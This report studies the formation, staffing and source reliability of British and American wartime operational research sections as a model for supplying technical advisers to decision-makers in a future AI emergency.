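# Wartime operational research as a model for staffing technical advice in an AI emergency

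## What operational research sections were, and the question for AI

Operational research is the quantitative study of ongoing operations, done to help those in charge decide how to conduct the next ones. It began in Britain just before the Second World War, when scientists who had developed radar began working with the air force officers who had to use it. By the end of the war, every Command of the Royal Air Force (RAF) had an operational research section, a small group of mostly civilian scientists who worked inside a military headquarters and answered to its commander. The British army and navy and the American forces had similar groups. The scientists measured what aircraft, ships and guns were achieving and recommended changes, but gave no orders.

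A government or an AI company may someday have only days to decide what to do about a dangerous AI system, and the people with the authority to decide may not understand the system well enough to judge the evidence. Britain faced a broadly similar problem in 1939 and dealt with it partly by moving scientists into military headquarters.

### Headquarters and Commands

The Air Ministry in London administered the RAF and helped form strategy, but it left the daily conduct of the air war to the Commands, major branches of the service that each had their own headquarters and commander-in-chief. RAF instructors taught officers this division of labour from a précis of June 1945, *Officers advanced training school* (IBCC Digital Archive, 1945). Commands at home usually handled one type of operation each, while those overseas handled every type within a region.

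At a headquarters, the commander-in-chief decided what to attack or defend and with what forces. Staff officers in specialised branches prepared those decisions and carried them out. *Military Command and Control Organisation* (Francis and Crisp, 2008) reproduces the branch plan of Fighter Command's headquarters for January 1940. The plan has boxes for operations, intelligence, signals, training, armament, accounts and medical matters, but none for research, although a team of civilian scientists had worked at the headquarters since the outbreak of war. Bomber Command's headquarters had a staff of 237 soon after it moved to a site near High Wycombe in March 1940.

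The three Commands that matter most here date from July 1936, according to the RAF Museum's *British Military Aviation in 1936*. Fighter Command defended Britain against air attack and later escorted bombers and supported the armies. Bomber Command attacked Germany's forces, industry and economy, and tried to break its people's morale. Dyson, who served at Bomber Command's headquarters, estimates in his memoir *A Failure of Intelligence* (2006) that the Command absorbed about a quarter of the British war effort. Coastal Command, under the navy's operational control, kept the sea routes open to British shipping and tried to close them to the enemy. Its chief opponents were the U-boats, the German submarines that attacked merchant convoys.

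### Questions that officers were not trained to answer

The first chain of coastal radar stations measured an aircraft's range to within a mile or two, but measured direction so poorly that a single station might misplace the aircraft by as much as 20 miles. Staff in a "filter room" at Fighter Command's headquarters therefore used the ranges from two stations to draw two arcs, and placed the aircraft where they crossed. Height was harder, because stations often disagreed about it, and nobody ever found a satisfactory way to count the aircraft in a large formation. The staff had to decide which conflicting readings to believe while the raid was still approaching. The RAF's official history, *The Origins and Development of Operational Research in the Royal Air Force* (Air Ministry, 1963), records that the scientists at the headquarters ended up teaching them elementary probability.

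The same history gives three reasons for the unusual step of putting civilians in an operational headquarters. First, apart from two or three RAF officers, everyone who understood radar was a civilian at Bawdsey, the research station on the Suffolk coast. Second, the RAF's technical officers tended to take more interest in the equipment than in what it meant for the conduct of the war. Third, civilians who watched radar in use could tell their colleagues at Bawdsey what the next devices should do.

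The difficulty in the U-boat war was instead that evidence was scarce. Crews might fly several hundred hours for one sighting, and the attack that followed was over in minutes. In 1941 only 2 or 3% of attacks on a visible U-boat were lethal. A pilot could fly a whole tour without learning whether the depth charges (bombs that explode under water) went off at the right depth, since most attacks failed whatever the pilot did. Only someone who pooled the reports of many crews could hope to tell a bad method from bad luck. By 1944 about 40% of attacks on a visible U-boat were lethal, and Coastal Command's scientists claimed some of the credit.

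Patrick Blackett, the physicist who founded the Coastal Command section, made the general case in a 1941 note, *Scientists at the Operational Level*. He argued that many problems of war depend on probability and the theory of errors, in which scientists, unlike officers in general, are trained. In one of his examples, a technical department calculates that weapon A is 50 per cent more efficient than weapon B, but over some period of operations A scores two successes and B scores four. Blackett asks whether this proves that B is better.

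Blackett's tool for such questions was the Poisson distribution, which describes how much a count of rare events varies by chance. If the average number of hits in a given time is m, the chance of exactly x hits is e⁻ᵐmˣ/x!. Suppose that crews used both weapons equally often and that A was 50 per cent better. A would then account for three in every five successes on average, but in a run of six successes it would score two or fewer about 18 per cent of the time by chance. Such a result is only weak evidence against A, and a commander who withdrew A because of it could easily be discarding the better weapon.

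Besides the lack of training, Blackett pointed out a second problem, that the ablest officers necessarily held executive posts and so had no time for detailed analysis, even if they had the aptitude for it.

### What counted as operational research

The term "operational research" seems to have come from A. P. Rowe, who ran Bawdsey in 1938, and it first meant research on fitting radar into air tactics. By 1941 it covered any research that helped officers plan operations, with or without new technology, according to *The Origins of OR*, an annotated bibliography from INFORMS, the American professional society for the subject. Robert Watson-Watt, the radar pioneer and Bawdsey's first superintendent, later proposed a stricter test. The investigation had to use scientific method, concern actual operations that were current, recent or impending, be requested by those responsible for them, and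 aim to make similar operations more effective and economical in future.

A definition that required a request would exclude much of what the sections did. Harold Larnder, who led the first section, wrote in 1943 that a section might report on a subject because someone had asked it to or because it felt it should. A definition that includes unrequested reports is therefore more accurate, and it is also more relevant to anyone who wants advisers to raise dangers nobody has asked about.

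Designing weapons was the job of separate technical establishments, the government laboratories that built and tested equipment away from operations. The Telecommunications Research Establishment, for instance, developed radio aids to help bombers find their targets, and Bomber Command's section then worked out how accurately crews used them over Germany and how they might use them better. The laboratories could not easily do this analysis themselves, because secrecy kept most operational records inside the headquarters. Blackett wanted the section to tell the laboratories what happened in battle and tell the staff what was technically possible.

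Intelligence officers supplied much of the data. At Bomber Command they questioned crews about each raid, while photographic interpreters determined where the aircraft had been when the bombs fell and what damage the bombs had done. The operational researchers used these reports to work out why some raids succeeded and others failed. They needed to know about the enemy, but they mainly studied their own side's performance.

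Operational research was harder to keep separate from statistics. Operational researchers need figures, and once a headquarters has found someone to produce them, it keeps asking for more. The Air Ministry described this as a trap, because routine tabulation could leave a section no time for original questions. At Fighter Command, the statistical work enlarged the staff and lowered its overall scientific quality. Coastal Command's section refused the work, and a separate statistical unit took it on. Bomber Command gave it to a small subsection with punched-card machines.

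The historian William Thomas, in OR/MS Today's *History of OR* (2015), describes wartime operational research as largely gathering and sifting evidence to see whether tactics needed rethinking. Little of it involved mathematical modelling. Linear programming, queuing theory and the other mathematical techniques that now define the profession came into it after the war.

### People and numbers

A few people recur in this history. Sir Henry Tizard, rector of Imperial College in London, chaired the Air Ministry's committee on the science of air defence and by 1936 had scientists and officers studying interception together. Larnder, a communications engineer, led Fighter Command's section and later Coastal Command's. Blackett, a former naval officer and future Nobel laureate, advised the army's Anti-Aircraft Command before going to Coastal Command. In January 1942 he became director of naval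 operational research at the Admiralty, the navy's ministry. Basil Dickins, a government scientist, ran the section at Bomber Command under its commander-in-chief, Sir Arthur Harris.

C. H. Waddington, a biologist, succeeded Larnder at Coastal Command and wrote a book on the campaign against the U-boats. Solly Zuckerman, an anatomist, studied the effects of bombing on the ground and advised the commander of the Allied air forces for the invasion of France. Philip Morse, a physicist from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led operational research in the US Navy. Freeman Dyson, later a prominent physicist, joined Dickins's section in July 1943 at the age of 19.

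Few people did this work. At the end of March 1945 the Air Ministry counted 200 scientific officers doing operational research in RAF commands at home and overseas. Bomber Command's section had 48 scientific officers and 34 assistants in 1944. Coastal Command's never had more than about 25 members.

In the army, the Army Operational Research Group grew partly out of Blackett's anti-aircraft team, and other sections served with the armies in the field. The navy kept its scientists together at the Admiralty and sent observers to the fleets when needed. The US Eighth Air Force, which bombed Germany from bases in England, formed an Operational Analysis Section in October 1942, and Dickins's staff trained its first members. The US Navy organized its Anti-Submarine Warfare Operational Research Group around a problem instead of a headquarters, so the group served the army's airmen as well as the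 navy.

### How far to trust the sources

The official history is indispensable but obviously biased. It relies mainly on accounts that the sections wrote about themselves after the war for the Air Ministry's science directorate. The ministry was then considering the future of operational research in peacetime, so the writers had some reason to show that it deserved to continue. The closing chapter collects tributes from air marshals, but it also records that the Middle East section reached full strength only after the Battle of El Alamein, when the most critical period of the desert air war had passed. Such admissions deserve more weight than the tributes, because a service has little motive to invent them. For Fighter Command, there is little published work to check the official version against. INFORMS lists no other published history of that section, though many of its wartime papers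 survive in the National Archives at Kew.

Memoirs are slanted by the positions their writers held. Dyson worked in a trailer behind the main buildings at Bomber Command, and remembered Dickins as a civil servant who told Harris what Harris wanted to hear. His account is valuable evidence of the junior staff's mood, but weaker evidence of how Dickins and Harris dealt with each other in private, which a 19-year-old analyst would seldom have seen. Dyson also credited Blackett with inventing the system to advise the navy, but the section at Fighter Command was at work more than two years before Blackett went to the Admiralty. Writing six decades later, Dyson placed the raid on the Ruhr dams in March 1943, when it took place in May.

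Historians who work from archives can correct both kinds of account. Thomas found that the founders had very different aims, and that some attached enormous significance to the work after the war. J. D. Bernal, a crystallographer and Marxist who had worked on the effects of bombing, thought it marked a new epoch in which science would plan human progress. The official history is less cautious, and quotes Bernal for the view that Germany's neglect of operational research contributed to its defeat. He may be right, but he was not neutral. Historians also have loyalties that may affect their judgment. Thomas was writing as a member of the profession's history committee. Randall Wakelam, who wrote a book on Bomber Command's section, is a former military helicopter pilot, according to the author's note to his *Bomber Harris and Precision Bombing* (2012). He may be readier than Dyson to see a commander's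 difficulties.

### The question for AI

In this report, an AI emergency is a period in which an AI system, or its misuse or theft, threatens serious harm and decisions must be made within days or weeks. AI safety expertise is technical skill in finding, measuring and reducing the ways AI systems can cause such harm. It overlaps with skill in building AI systems, much as knowledge of radar overlapped with knowledge of how to use it in combat. But a person may have much of one skill and little of the other.

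Ministers would need this expertise to judge whether to use their legal powers, and the officials who brief them would need it to tell strong evidence from weak. Executives at frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, would need it too, because they control the systems and hold most of the data about them. These companies already employ many technical experts, but an executive may still lack someone whose job is to study how a system is behaving in use and report the findings directly, even when acting on them would be expensive.

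The wartime record can help with four practical questions. How quickly can an institution find such people and put them to work with no prior arrangements? Which of them will advise well, given that a distinguished researcher may make a poor adviser? What leads a commander, a minister or a chief executive to trust a newcomer's figures over the judgement of experienced staff? And how do advisers fail once they have full access to the data and work closely with the person who decides?

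## How the sections were formed in weeks and months

When Britain declared war in September 1939, a team of civilian scientists was already working at Fighter Command's headquarters in Stanmore, on the edge of London. They were there because the head of a research station and an RAF squadron leader had reached an informal understanding, and because the commander-in-chief had seen the team at work that summer and asked to keep it. This last step was improvised, but scientists and air force officers had by then worked together on air defence for nearly five years, and the later sections could copy what that work had produced.

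### From the Tizard committee to the air exercises

Between the wars the Air Ministry kept in touch with university scientists through a standing committee on aeronautical research, so it knew whom to ask when it needed help. But in 1928 a government sub-committee on anti-aircraft research concluded that listening for approaching aircraft was the only method with any hope of success, and it stopped work that November. Six years later H. E. Wimperis, the ministry's director of scientific research, pointed out that the arrangements for warning of a raid were still primitive. At his suggestion the ministry set up the committee on air defence that Tizard chaired. Its members included Wimperis, Rowe, Blackett and the physiologist A. V. Hill.

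In May 1935 Watson-Watt and a staff of nine began radar experiments on a disused airfield at Orfordness, on the Suffolk coast, with £12,300 for the first year. By the end of July they could detect an aircraft 39 miles away. The work moved down the coast to Bawdsey in 1936.

A fighter pilot who knew that a bomber was 39 miles away still needed to know where to fly to meet it. In 1936, at Tizard's instigation, a small team of RAF officers began trials at Biggin Hill, an airfield south-east of London, to find out how controllers on the ground could use radar to direct fighters to a bomber. Dickins, who later ran the section at Bomber Command, was the team's scientific officer. Over eighteen months to two years, the trials produced the method of interception that Fighter Command used in the Battle of Britain and showed what equipment a control room would need. The team began well before there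 was a chain of radar stations, and even in 1938 the chain consisted of five stations in south-east England. If the RAF had waited for the stations before starting the trials, it would probably have entered the war with good equipment but no settled method of fighting with it.

The next problem at Bawdsey was how to combine the reports of several stations into one picture for the people directing the fighters. According to Radar Pages' *Radar Personalities*, Watson-Watt set up a group for this in 1937, and it developed the filter room in close collaboration with the RAF. By the air exercises of August 1938, a small team under E. C. Williams was studying how staff plotted, sorted and passed on the reports. The team arranged test flights, drew the tracks on paper, and used them to work out each station's directional error. They also found that RAF operators who had worked the sets for two or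 three hours a day over six months were better at it than the scientists who had developed the equipment.

Rowe sent three men as a second team to the operations rooms of the fighter groups that made up the Command. They watched the controllers deal with information from the radar chain, and the RAF adopted most of their recommendations at once. G. A. Roberts, one of the three, started with circuits and communications equipment and ended up studying the whole control system, which was the responsibility of the officer in charge of it. No one seems to have planned this change, but Roberts could hardly have judged whether the equipment was useful without asking what the controller was trying to do.

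### The summer of 1939

If war came, Bawdsey's staff were to move to Dundee, several hundred miles from the headquarters that depended on them. Rowe and Squadron Leader R. G. Hart, who ran the radar stations, therefore agreed between themselves that a few scientists would stay in the south and form a research section at Fighter Command. Meanwhile Williams's team had gone to Stanmore to observe the filter room during the summer exercises, its first major test with the RAF in charge. The team was so useful to the staff that Sir Hugh Dowding, the commander-in-chief, asked for a permanent section there. At about the same time, Dowding's senior staff officer, Keith Park, pressed Bawdsey to release Roberts's team as well. Larnder took charge of the combined group.

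Dowding had seen what this team could do before he asked for it, so he did not have to take the value of scientists on trust. It helped that the first trial took place in an exercise, when a useless team would have done little harm.

The Air Ministry had three reasons for admitting civilians: they had rare knowledge of radar, they were useful to Bawdsey's designers, and they were willing to look beyond the equipment to its effect on the fighting. The first two apply only to people from Bawdsey. Only the third would justify putting scientists in a headquarters that had no new device to master, and the RAF took much longer to act on that reason alone.

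The arrangement was still unfinished at Stanmore. Larnder was officially a liaison officer, and Bawdsey continued to administer the section. The original team was too small to keep a continuous watch in the filter room, so the section recruited more civilians to do it until women air force officers could take over. Dowding's successor, Sir Sholto Douglas, insisted that the section answer to him for its work. It took the name Operational Research Section only in about June 1941.

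The first section took about a year to form and nearly three to reach its final shape, counting from August 1938, when Williams's team first worked in the exercises. Counting from 1934 would overstate the time needed to found a section, because much of the time since then went into inventing radar.

### How the idea spread in Britain

Bomber Command shows that good scientific contacts were not enough to produce a section. In January 1937 the Secretary of State for Air formed a second committee, on offensive air operations, with Tizard again as chairman and the same scientists as members. Special trials were held in 1937 and 1938 to measure bombing accuracy. Yet no team of scientists joined the headquarters, and Bomber Command had no section for the first two years of the war. This was most likely because it had no equivalent of the radar chain, a new system that obviously would not work without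 the people who had made it.

The army was the first to copy the method. When German aircraft began heavy night raids on Britain in the autumn of 1940, anti-aircraft gunners had to fire at bombers they could not see, using unfamiliar radar sets. General Sir Frederick Pile, who led Anti-Aircraft Command, made Blackett his scientific adviser, and by September Blackett had started a research group at Savoy Hill House in London. Its members, soon known as "Blackett's Circus", had scientific training but no special knowledge of radio, and they spent many of the nights of the London raids on the gun sites. They found, among other things, that sloping ground and nearby metal huts made the radar less accurate, and the army had to lay mats of wire netting around the receivers to create a level surface. The method could therefore work without the Bawdsey staff, though the group did not start entirely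 from nothing, since Blackett had belonged to Tizard's committee from the beginning.

Scientists also came to Coastal Command with radar. In the autumn of 1940 J. C. Kendrew arrived from the Telecommunications Research Establishment, Bawdsey's successor, to teach squadrons to use airborne radar to find ships and submarines. His work was more instruction and liaison than research. Blackett became the commander-in-chief's scientific adviser in March 1941, Larnder came from Fighter Command to advise on setting up a section, and it opened in June.

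Bomber Command got its section less directly. An official of the Ministry of Aircraft Production began to study bomber losses in June 1940, on the advice of Tizard's committee. Dickins took over that August and wrote monthly reports on how German fighters intercepted the bombers. A radio specialist joined the headquarters in April 1941, and Roberts replaced him in July. By then members of the War Cabinet doubted whether the bombers were hitting much. In August 1941 the commander-in-chief, Sir Richard Peirse, asked for a section like those at Fighter and Coastal Commands, and he had one on 18 September. The section formed quickly after his request, but Dickins had already been studying the Command's losses for a year, and Roberts had been doing operational research since before the war.

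New sections could be formed quickly partly because the first one, at Fighter Command, kept giving up its most experienced people. Larnder, Williams, Cole and others left to lead sections elsewhere, and schoolmasters with degrees in physics or mathematics took many of the vacant places at Stanmore. According to the Air Ministry's history, Fighter Command supplied the head of every later RAF section except Bomber Command's, where Roberts was second-in-command. That slightly overstates its contribution, because Blackett, the first head at Coastal Command, came from the anti-aircraft work.

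The other services adapted the model. Blackett moved to the Admiralty in January 1942, and the new department took shape soon afterwards. The army was slower to look beyond air defence. In May 1941 it merged Blackett's old group with a school that had trained some 60 scientists in radar, and placed the combined group inside a technical establishment under the Ministry of Supply. The group began to study other military operations about a year later, and separated from the establishment only in February 1943. By then it was growing into eight sections, whose subjects ranged from signals to land mines.

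### The American groups

The US Navy started its group during a shipping disaster. U-boats sank more than 400 ships off the Atlantic coast and in the Caribbean in the first half of 1942, according to the *History* by CNA, the research organisation descended from the group. That March Morse saw a tanker with its bow torn open by a torpedo. He wondered who was analysing the threat, and nobody was. He had already spent months working on underwater acoustics for the war effort, and was frustrated that officers would not discuss tactics or strategy with civilians.

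A few days later Captain Wilder Baker, who headed a new anti-submarine unit in Boston, sent for Morse. Baker had spent two months in Britain and met Blackett there, and HistoryNet describes the group he wanted as an almost exact copy of the British one. Morse started work on 1 April. Finding people was the hard part, because work on radar, rockets and the atomic bomb had already absorbed many of the best scientists. Morse knew most of the physical scientists who had graduated from Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in the previous ten years, and he poached freely from other war projects, but it still took two months to recruit about six people.

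According to the Navy group's final report, ORG (1945), Columbia University employed the first members under a contract with the government's wartime office for scientific research, so the Navy did not have to hire them itself. In June the main part of the group moved to Washington and joined the headquarters of the commander-in-chief of the fleet. The same month, two members went to the naval headquarters in New York responsible for the eastern seaboard, and one went to its counterpart in Miami. By November others were in London, collecting British reports so that the Americans would not repeat work the British had already done. By the end of the war the group had about 80 scientists.

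The Eighth Air Force started earlier relative to its own campaign. In May 1942, three months before its bombers began operations, an officer on General Ira Eaker's staff talked to Dickins about forming an American section. Four scientists and two lawyers reached England in October. They first spent time in Bomber Command's section, where Dickins assigned E. A. Lovell, from his staff, to help them.

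Dickins could show the Americans how a section worked, but he could not give them data on their own operations. According to a review in The Strategy Bridge of Charles McArthur's history of the section, most of the analysts were completely new to the military, and the Eighth Air Force had no system for recording where its bombs fell or judging how accurate they were. The analysts had to devise one before they could compare one bomb group with another. The reviewer, an Air Force officer, thinks it was a great advantage that they arrived before the commanders knew exactly what to ask, because they had time to set up their methods before the bombing campaign grew in 1944. That seems right, because evidence was lost every month that the section went without a recording system.

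The intervals below are rough because some start from a request, others from a decision or a first conversation. The US Navy dates come from CNA and ORG, and the rest come from the Air Ministry's history.

| Headquarters | Starting point | Scientists in place | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighter Command | Team at work in exercises, August 1938 | September 1939 | About 13 months |
| Coastal Command | Blackett becomes adviser, March 1941 | June 1941 | About 3 months |
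| Bomber Command | Peirse's request, August 1941 | September 1941 | About 1 month |
| US Navy, Atlantic | Baker sends for Morse, March 1942 | June 1942 | About 3 months |
| US Eighth Air Force | Talks with Dickins, May 1942 | October 1942 | About 5 months |
| Flying Training Command | Visit by scientific advisers, 10 March 1944 | March 1944 | Under 3 weeks |

The last case shows how fast the process could become. Britain was short of manpower, and the Air Ministry wanted its training units to get more flying out of the same staff and aircraft. Two scientists from the ministry visited the commander-in-chief, and by the end of that month the Command had a section of ten scientific officers, led by a veteran of Fighter Command's section. By then there was an accepted model, a supply of experienced people, and nobody left to persuade. Coastal Command's section had also already worked on the same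 problem.

### Sections that arrived late

These intervals start when someone decided to act, and they do not include the worst delays. Some commanders asked for people late, and others asked in time but did not get enough.

The RAF's commander in the Middle East, Sir Arthur Tedder, agreed to a section in late 1941. It started work in Cairo in mid-February 1942 with three scientists. By the end of the month its leader, J. C. Bower, had drawn up a programme and asked London for more staff. Adequate reinforcements did not arrive until the following year, and Bower had to rely on people recruited locally from the air force. The section reached its maximum of 25 officers in May 1943, when the fighting in North Africa was ending and the Battle of El Alamein, the turning point of the desert campaign, was already months past.

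A small section could still be useful. In the first half of 1942 Bower's team promoted a radio beacon that let torpedo-carrying aircraft home on another aircraft watching an enemy convoy, and crews used it successfully that June. But the team did not begin to analyse bomber operations until late in 1942. The number of flying accidents rose from 188 in January to 325 in July, but the section could spare no one to work on them full time until October. By the time it arranged trials of radar to guide reconnaissance aircraft over the desert, the enemy was in full retreat, and the RAF understandably lost interest.

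Malta got no section. Larnder spent a fortnight there in April 1942, at the height of the air attacks on the island. The local commander was delighted with the results and asked for one operational researcher to stay permanently, but the Air Ministry had nobody to send.

A small section was supposed to go with the Allied force that landed in French North Africa in November 1942, but the planners failed to keep in touch with the Air Ministry office that dealt with operational research, and the section's members were not ready. Scarcity cannot explain this failure. The decision to send a section came only in February 1943. E. C. Williams took charge in April, found the planned staff far too small, and obtained approval for 15 scientific officers to work under him. There were almost no operational records in the theatre.

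Scientists were scarce, but the RAF also distributed them badly. In 1943 Fighter Command's section had 63 scientific officers, more than twice the maximum strength of the section in Cairo, although the threat to Britain from the air was much smaller than in 1940. Each section belonged to its commander, and no one in London had both the authority and the scientific standing to move people to where they were most needed. The Operational Research Centre, which the Air Ministry had created in October 1941, circulated reports and handled liaison but had no control over the sections. The Air Ministry did not appoint a scientific adviser until November 1943, and then the Ministry of Aircraft Production, which had supplied most of the scientists, objected that he would duplicate its work. The Air Ministry acknowledged in its history that no satisfactory system of central co-ordination emerged during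 the war.

The US Navy's group was better placed in this respect, because all its members belonged to one body with an office in Washington. The group credits this arrangement with letting it transfer people rapidly as the war changed. It had an interest in saying so, because it was then arguing for the same organisation in peacetime, but its postings support the claim. Analysts went to Brazil when U-boats became active there, and to Casablanca when the Navy wanted to close the Straits of Gibraltar to submarines. Even with central control, the group sent nobody to the Pacific until November 1943, almost two years after Pearl Harbor, because the Atlantic had taken all its effort.

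The British did better when they had a date to prepare for. The air forces that would support the invasion of France had a section from September 1942, 21 months before the landings. It was then part of the Command that trained with the army. Larnder formed another section at the Allied air headquarters in late 1943. Scientists in England therefore had time to test radar aids with the squadrons and explain them, which their colleagues in the desert had been unable to do.

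### The plan for a scientific reserve

After the war the Air Ministry and the Ministry of Aircraft Production asked the heads of the sections what should happen next. Nobody proposed to abolish operational research, though the sections would have to shrink with the air force. The harder question was how to avoid another shortage of scientists at the start of a war. The planners hoped to create a reserve of scientific officers whom the RAF could recall as soon as fighting broke out. Scientists would move between the universities, the services and the civil departments so that they stayed familiar with military problems. The planners also looked for ways to attract the best scientists, who disliked the work's secrecy and how little original research it allowed.

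The scheme proved largely impractical. The Air Ministry's history attributes this to the growing complexity of techniques and equipment, and mentions other factors without discussing them. The explanation is plausible but incomplete. In 1940 a capable physicist could learn in a few weeks how a radar chain worked, but someone who had left a section in 1945 would have had much more to learn by 1955. Reserve members need to keep practising, and people with careers elsewhere have little reason to do so. The problem would be at least as serious for a reserve of AI experts, since AI systems change faster than post-war aircraft did. For some years the RAF continued to rely mainly on people who had learned the work during the war.

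The US Navy kept a working group instead. In August 1945 Admiral Ernest King, the wartime head of the fleet, and James Forrestal, the Secretary of the Navy, agreed to continue it in peacetime, and MIT took over the contract. They thought a link with a university would protect its independence. The group also kept its punched-card records of naval operations, so it had both people and data when the Korean War began. Its analysts went into the field there, and CNA puts the research staff at 60 by the end of the war, not far below the 80 or so scientists of 1945.

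## Which backgrounds made good operational researchers

The Air Ministry's history lists five things a good operational researcher needed: some scientific or numerical training, skill at inductive reasoning, a practical outlook, imagination, and the ability to get other people to cooperate. Academic eminence is not on the list, and many members of the sections had none at the time. The history adds that engineers and physicists were the most successful, and that some scientists never grasped the principles of the work.

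Induction means drawing a general conclusion from particular cases, such as working out from many crews' combat reports how German fighters were finding the bombers. Laboratory scientists also use induction, but they can usually repeat an experiment until the result is clear, whereas operational researchers had to work with whatever the crews reported.

Bomber Command's use of Oboe shows what the Air Ministry probably meant by imagination and a practical outlook. Oboe was a very accurate radar system that told a crew when to release its bombs, but a pair of ground stations could guide only one aircraft at a time, so it seemed suitable only for small targets such as battleships. Dickins suggested fitting it to a few aircraft, which would drop markers for the rest of the force to aim at. Roberts worked out the details and organised the calibration, which was so precise that it exposed discrepancies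 in the survey grid. Since Dickins supplied most of the idea and Roberts made it work, a section could have both qualities even if few of its members had both.

When Morse recruited for the US Navy, he gave less weight to a practical outlook and deliberately chose people inclined towards theory. They spent a week working out the mathematics of searching for a U-boat before they would advise anyone. Morse thought this must have looked like procrastination to the officers, according to HistoryNet. Members learned the practical side later, when the group sent them to work at naval bases.

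Operational researchers did not always need charm to secure cooperation. Cecil Gordon, a biologist at Coastal Command, led a study of aircraft maintenance that produced a simple scheduling rule, which doubled the hours each aircraft could fly in a month. HistoryNet reports that a colleague remembered Gordon's "abrasive personality" and that an older officer called him marvellously efficient but "no gentleman". The Command adopted the method anyway. Gordon's advantage was that any station commander could check the result by counting flying hours. A researcher whose findings were harder to check would have needed more goodwill.

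### The teams that the sections recruited

Blackett wanted clever people, whatever their specialty, who understood mathematics and would question a military rule that everyone else accepted. His anti-aircraft group included physiologists, physicists, mathematicians and surveyors, and the teams below were just as mixed. The figures for Coastal Command come from one of its recruits, quoted by HistoryNet, and the figures for Fighter Command and the Eighth Air Force come from the Air Ministry.

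| Team | Size | Backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Fighter Command | 63 scientific officers in 1943 | Mostly engineers at first, later also physicists, several botanists, a biologist, a mineralogist, a statistician, and graduates in English and geography |
| Coastal Command | 17 | 8 physiologists and biologists, 4 mathematicians, 3 physicists, 2 astronomers |
| US Eighth Air Force, October 1942 | 6 | 4 scientists, 2 lawyers |
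| US Navy | About 80 by 1945 | Mathematicians, theoretical physicists, biologists and insurance actuaries |

Lancaster University gives a slightly different list for Coastal Command, with three communications experts and no astronomers, and says the section averaged 16 members. The membership may have changed between the two counts. Each list includes only three physicists.

Many of these people worked on subjects far from their own. Fighter Command's mineralogist became an expert on gun harmonisation, setting a fighter's guns so that their fire meets at a chosen distance. A senior insurance executive proved useful on a radar team, although the section had few other people from business. Other RAF sections employed archaeologists and economists. After the war a Dr Gordon, presumably the same biologist, praised the sections for ignoring boundaries between subjects and compared their atmosphere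 to that of the early Royal Society.

The army's experience suggests that knowledge of the operation being studied could matter more than a degree subject. In 1944 the physicist Basil Schonland became scientific adviser at General Montgomery's headquarters and strengthened the research section bound for Normandy, as Copp recounts in *Operation Research and 21 Army Group* (1994). The most important of his new men was Michael Swann, who had a shortened Cambridge degree in zoology and a crash course in radar, but had also led research at the army's infantry school. The section also had H. A. Sargeaunt, who had spent several months with a tank brigade, and John Fairlie, a Canadian mechanical engineer who had served briefly in a field artillery regiment and then studied the accuracy of its guns.

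The Americans recruited more widely than the British. J. M. Harlan, a lawyer and later a US Supreme Court justice, led the Eighth Air Force's section. As it grew, it took in architects, economists, business analysts and a newsman, according to The Strategy Bridge's *Reviewing Operations Analysis in the Eighth Air Force*. General Henry Arnold, commander of the US Army Air Forces, also put lawyers alongside mathematicians, physicists and engineers on a Committee of Operations Analysts in Washington, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Question of What to Target*.

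The argument for lawyers was that someone who had worked successfully with expert witnesses and advisers could master a new problem quickly and prepare a case. That skill is useful, and a scientist who has found something important may well lack it. But a commander also needs to hear the weak points in the evidence, and a lawyer may be used to letting the other side point those out. The argument for actuaries is more straightforward. They estimate the chance of uncommon losses from records of many similar cases, and the navy needed similar estimates for ships and submarines.

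### Why the engineers and physicists may have looked best

The Air Ministry does not explain how it measured success. Nobody ran a controlled comparison in which people from different disciplines worked on the same problem and a judge assessed their answers without knowing who wrote them. The success of the engineers and physicists could therefore have several other explanations.

Many physicists were already working on radar. Blackett had foreseen the shortage of physicists and filled his group from other sciences, so by August 1941 the army's operational researchers were mainly biologists and physiologists. Most of the engineers and physicists who reached the early RAF sections had helped to build or test the radar chain. Unlike a botanist who joined in 1942, they understood the equipment that puzzled the officers most, and they arrived first, when there were still many simple improvements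 to make.

Another is that the numbers were small. If a team has three physicists, one exceptional physicist can make physicists in general look good. Coastal Command had E. J. Williams, who wrote the section's most admired early report, on attacks against U-boats. He would probably have stood out in any group, so his success is weak evidence of how the next physicist would have done. Biologists also did well in the section. Waddington was its last head, and Gordon's work on maintenance was one of its clearest successes. Biologists may even have had some advantage, since they were used to variable and incomplete data.

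The Air Ministry also relied on accounts by the sections, several of which engineers and physicists had led. These men were well placed to see who did good work, but they may have recognised it more easily in people who thought as they did.

Later fame also makes the wartime recruits look more distinguished than they were when they were hired. Lancaster University counts two Nobel laureates and five Fellows of the Royal Society among Coastal Command's researchers, but both Nobel prizes came after the war, and the Air Ministry says its own six Fellows were elected "then or later". Many operational researchers came from the Tots and Quots, a dining club for young scientists that Zuckerman founded. According to the International Churchill Society (2022), none of its members was a Fellow when they were meeting for dinner in Soho, but all of them eventually became one. A recruiter in 1940 would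 have seen promising people in their twenties and thirties, and could not have known which of them would become famous.

Historians have also paid more attention to the academics than to the people who started the work. In an interview for The Santiago Boys, the historian David Edgerton traces operational research to scientific civil servants who were developing radio and weapons, and places Blackett, Bernal and Zuckerman in a later group. The record at Fighter Command supports him. E. C. Williams was the only one of the permanent civil servants at the core of its operational research section who had done academic research, and the other senior members were engineers.

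The RAF once investigated what kind of person suited a new technical job, working in the filter room. At first, its selection centre at Uxbridge had only a vague idea of what the work involved and believed that stockbrokers would be good at it. The officers it sent were able but unsuited to the work. Fighter Command's operational research section then helped to select the trainees and brought in the Cambridge Psychological Laboratory. Nobody seems to have taken similar care in choosing the scientists for operational research.

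### Different jobs within a section

The Air Ministry's five qualities describe a good analyst, but a section also needed people to lead it, prepare its data and explain what happened on operations. The Air Ministry credited leading scientists such as Tizard, Bernal and Zuckerman with much of the most original thinking. It considered the work of Larnder and Dickins equally valuable because they were practical men who could help officers with the problems of the day.

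Eminence could still help the person who had to deliver the findings. Dyson thought Blackett had two advantages over Dickins: a scientific reputation that allowed him to threaten to resign, and naval service that earned him the admirals' respect. Neither would have improved his calculations, so the Air Ministry may be right that most members of a section did not need to be eminent, even if its head sometimes did.

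The head also had to manage people, which took a surprising amount of time even in small sections. Coastal Command's section had no more than about 25 members, but by mid-1943 Larnder was spending so much time directing junior staff that he risked neglecting the commander-in-chief's most urgent questions. He appointed a deputy and divided the section into four groups, two of which he and the deputy led themselves.

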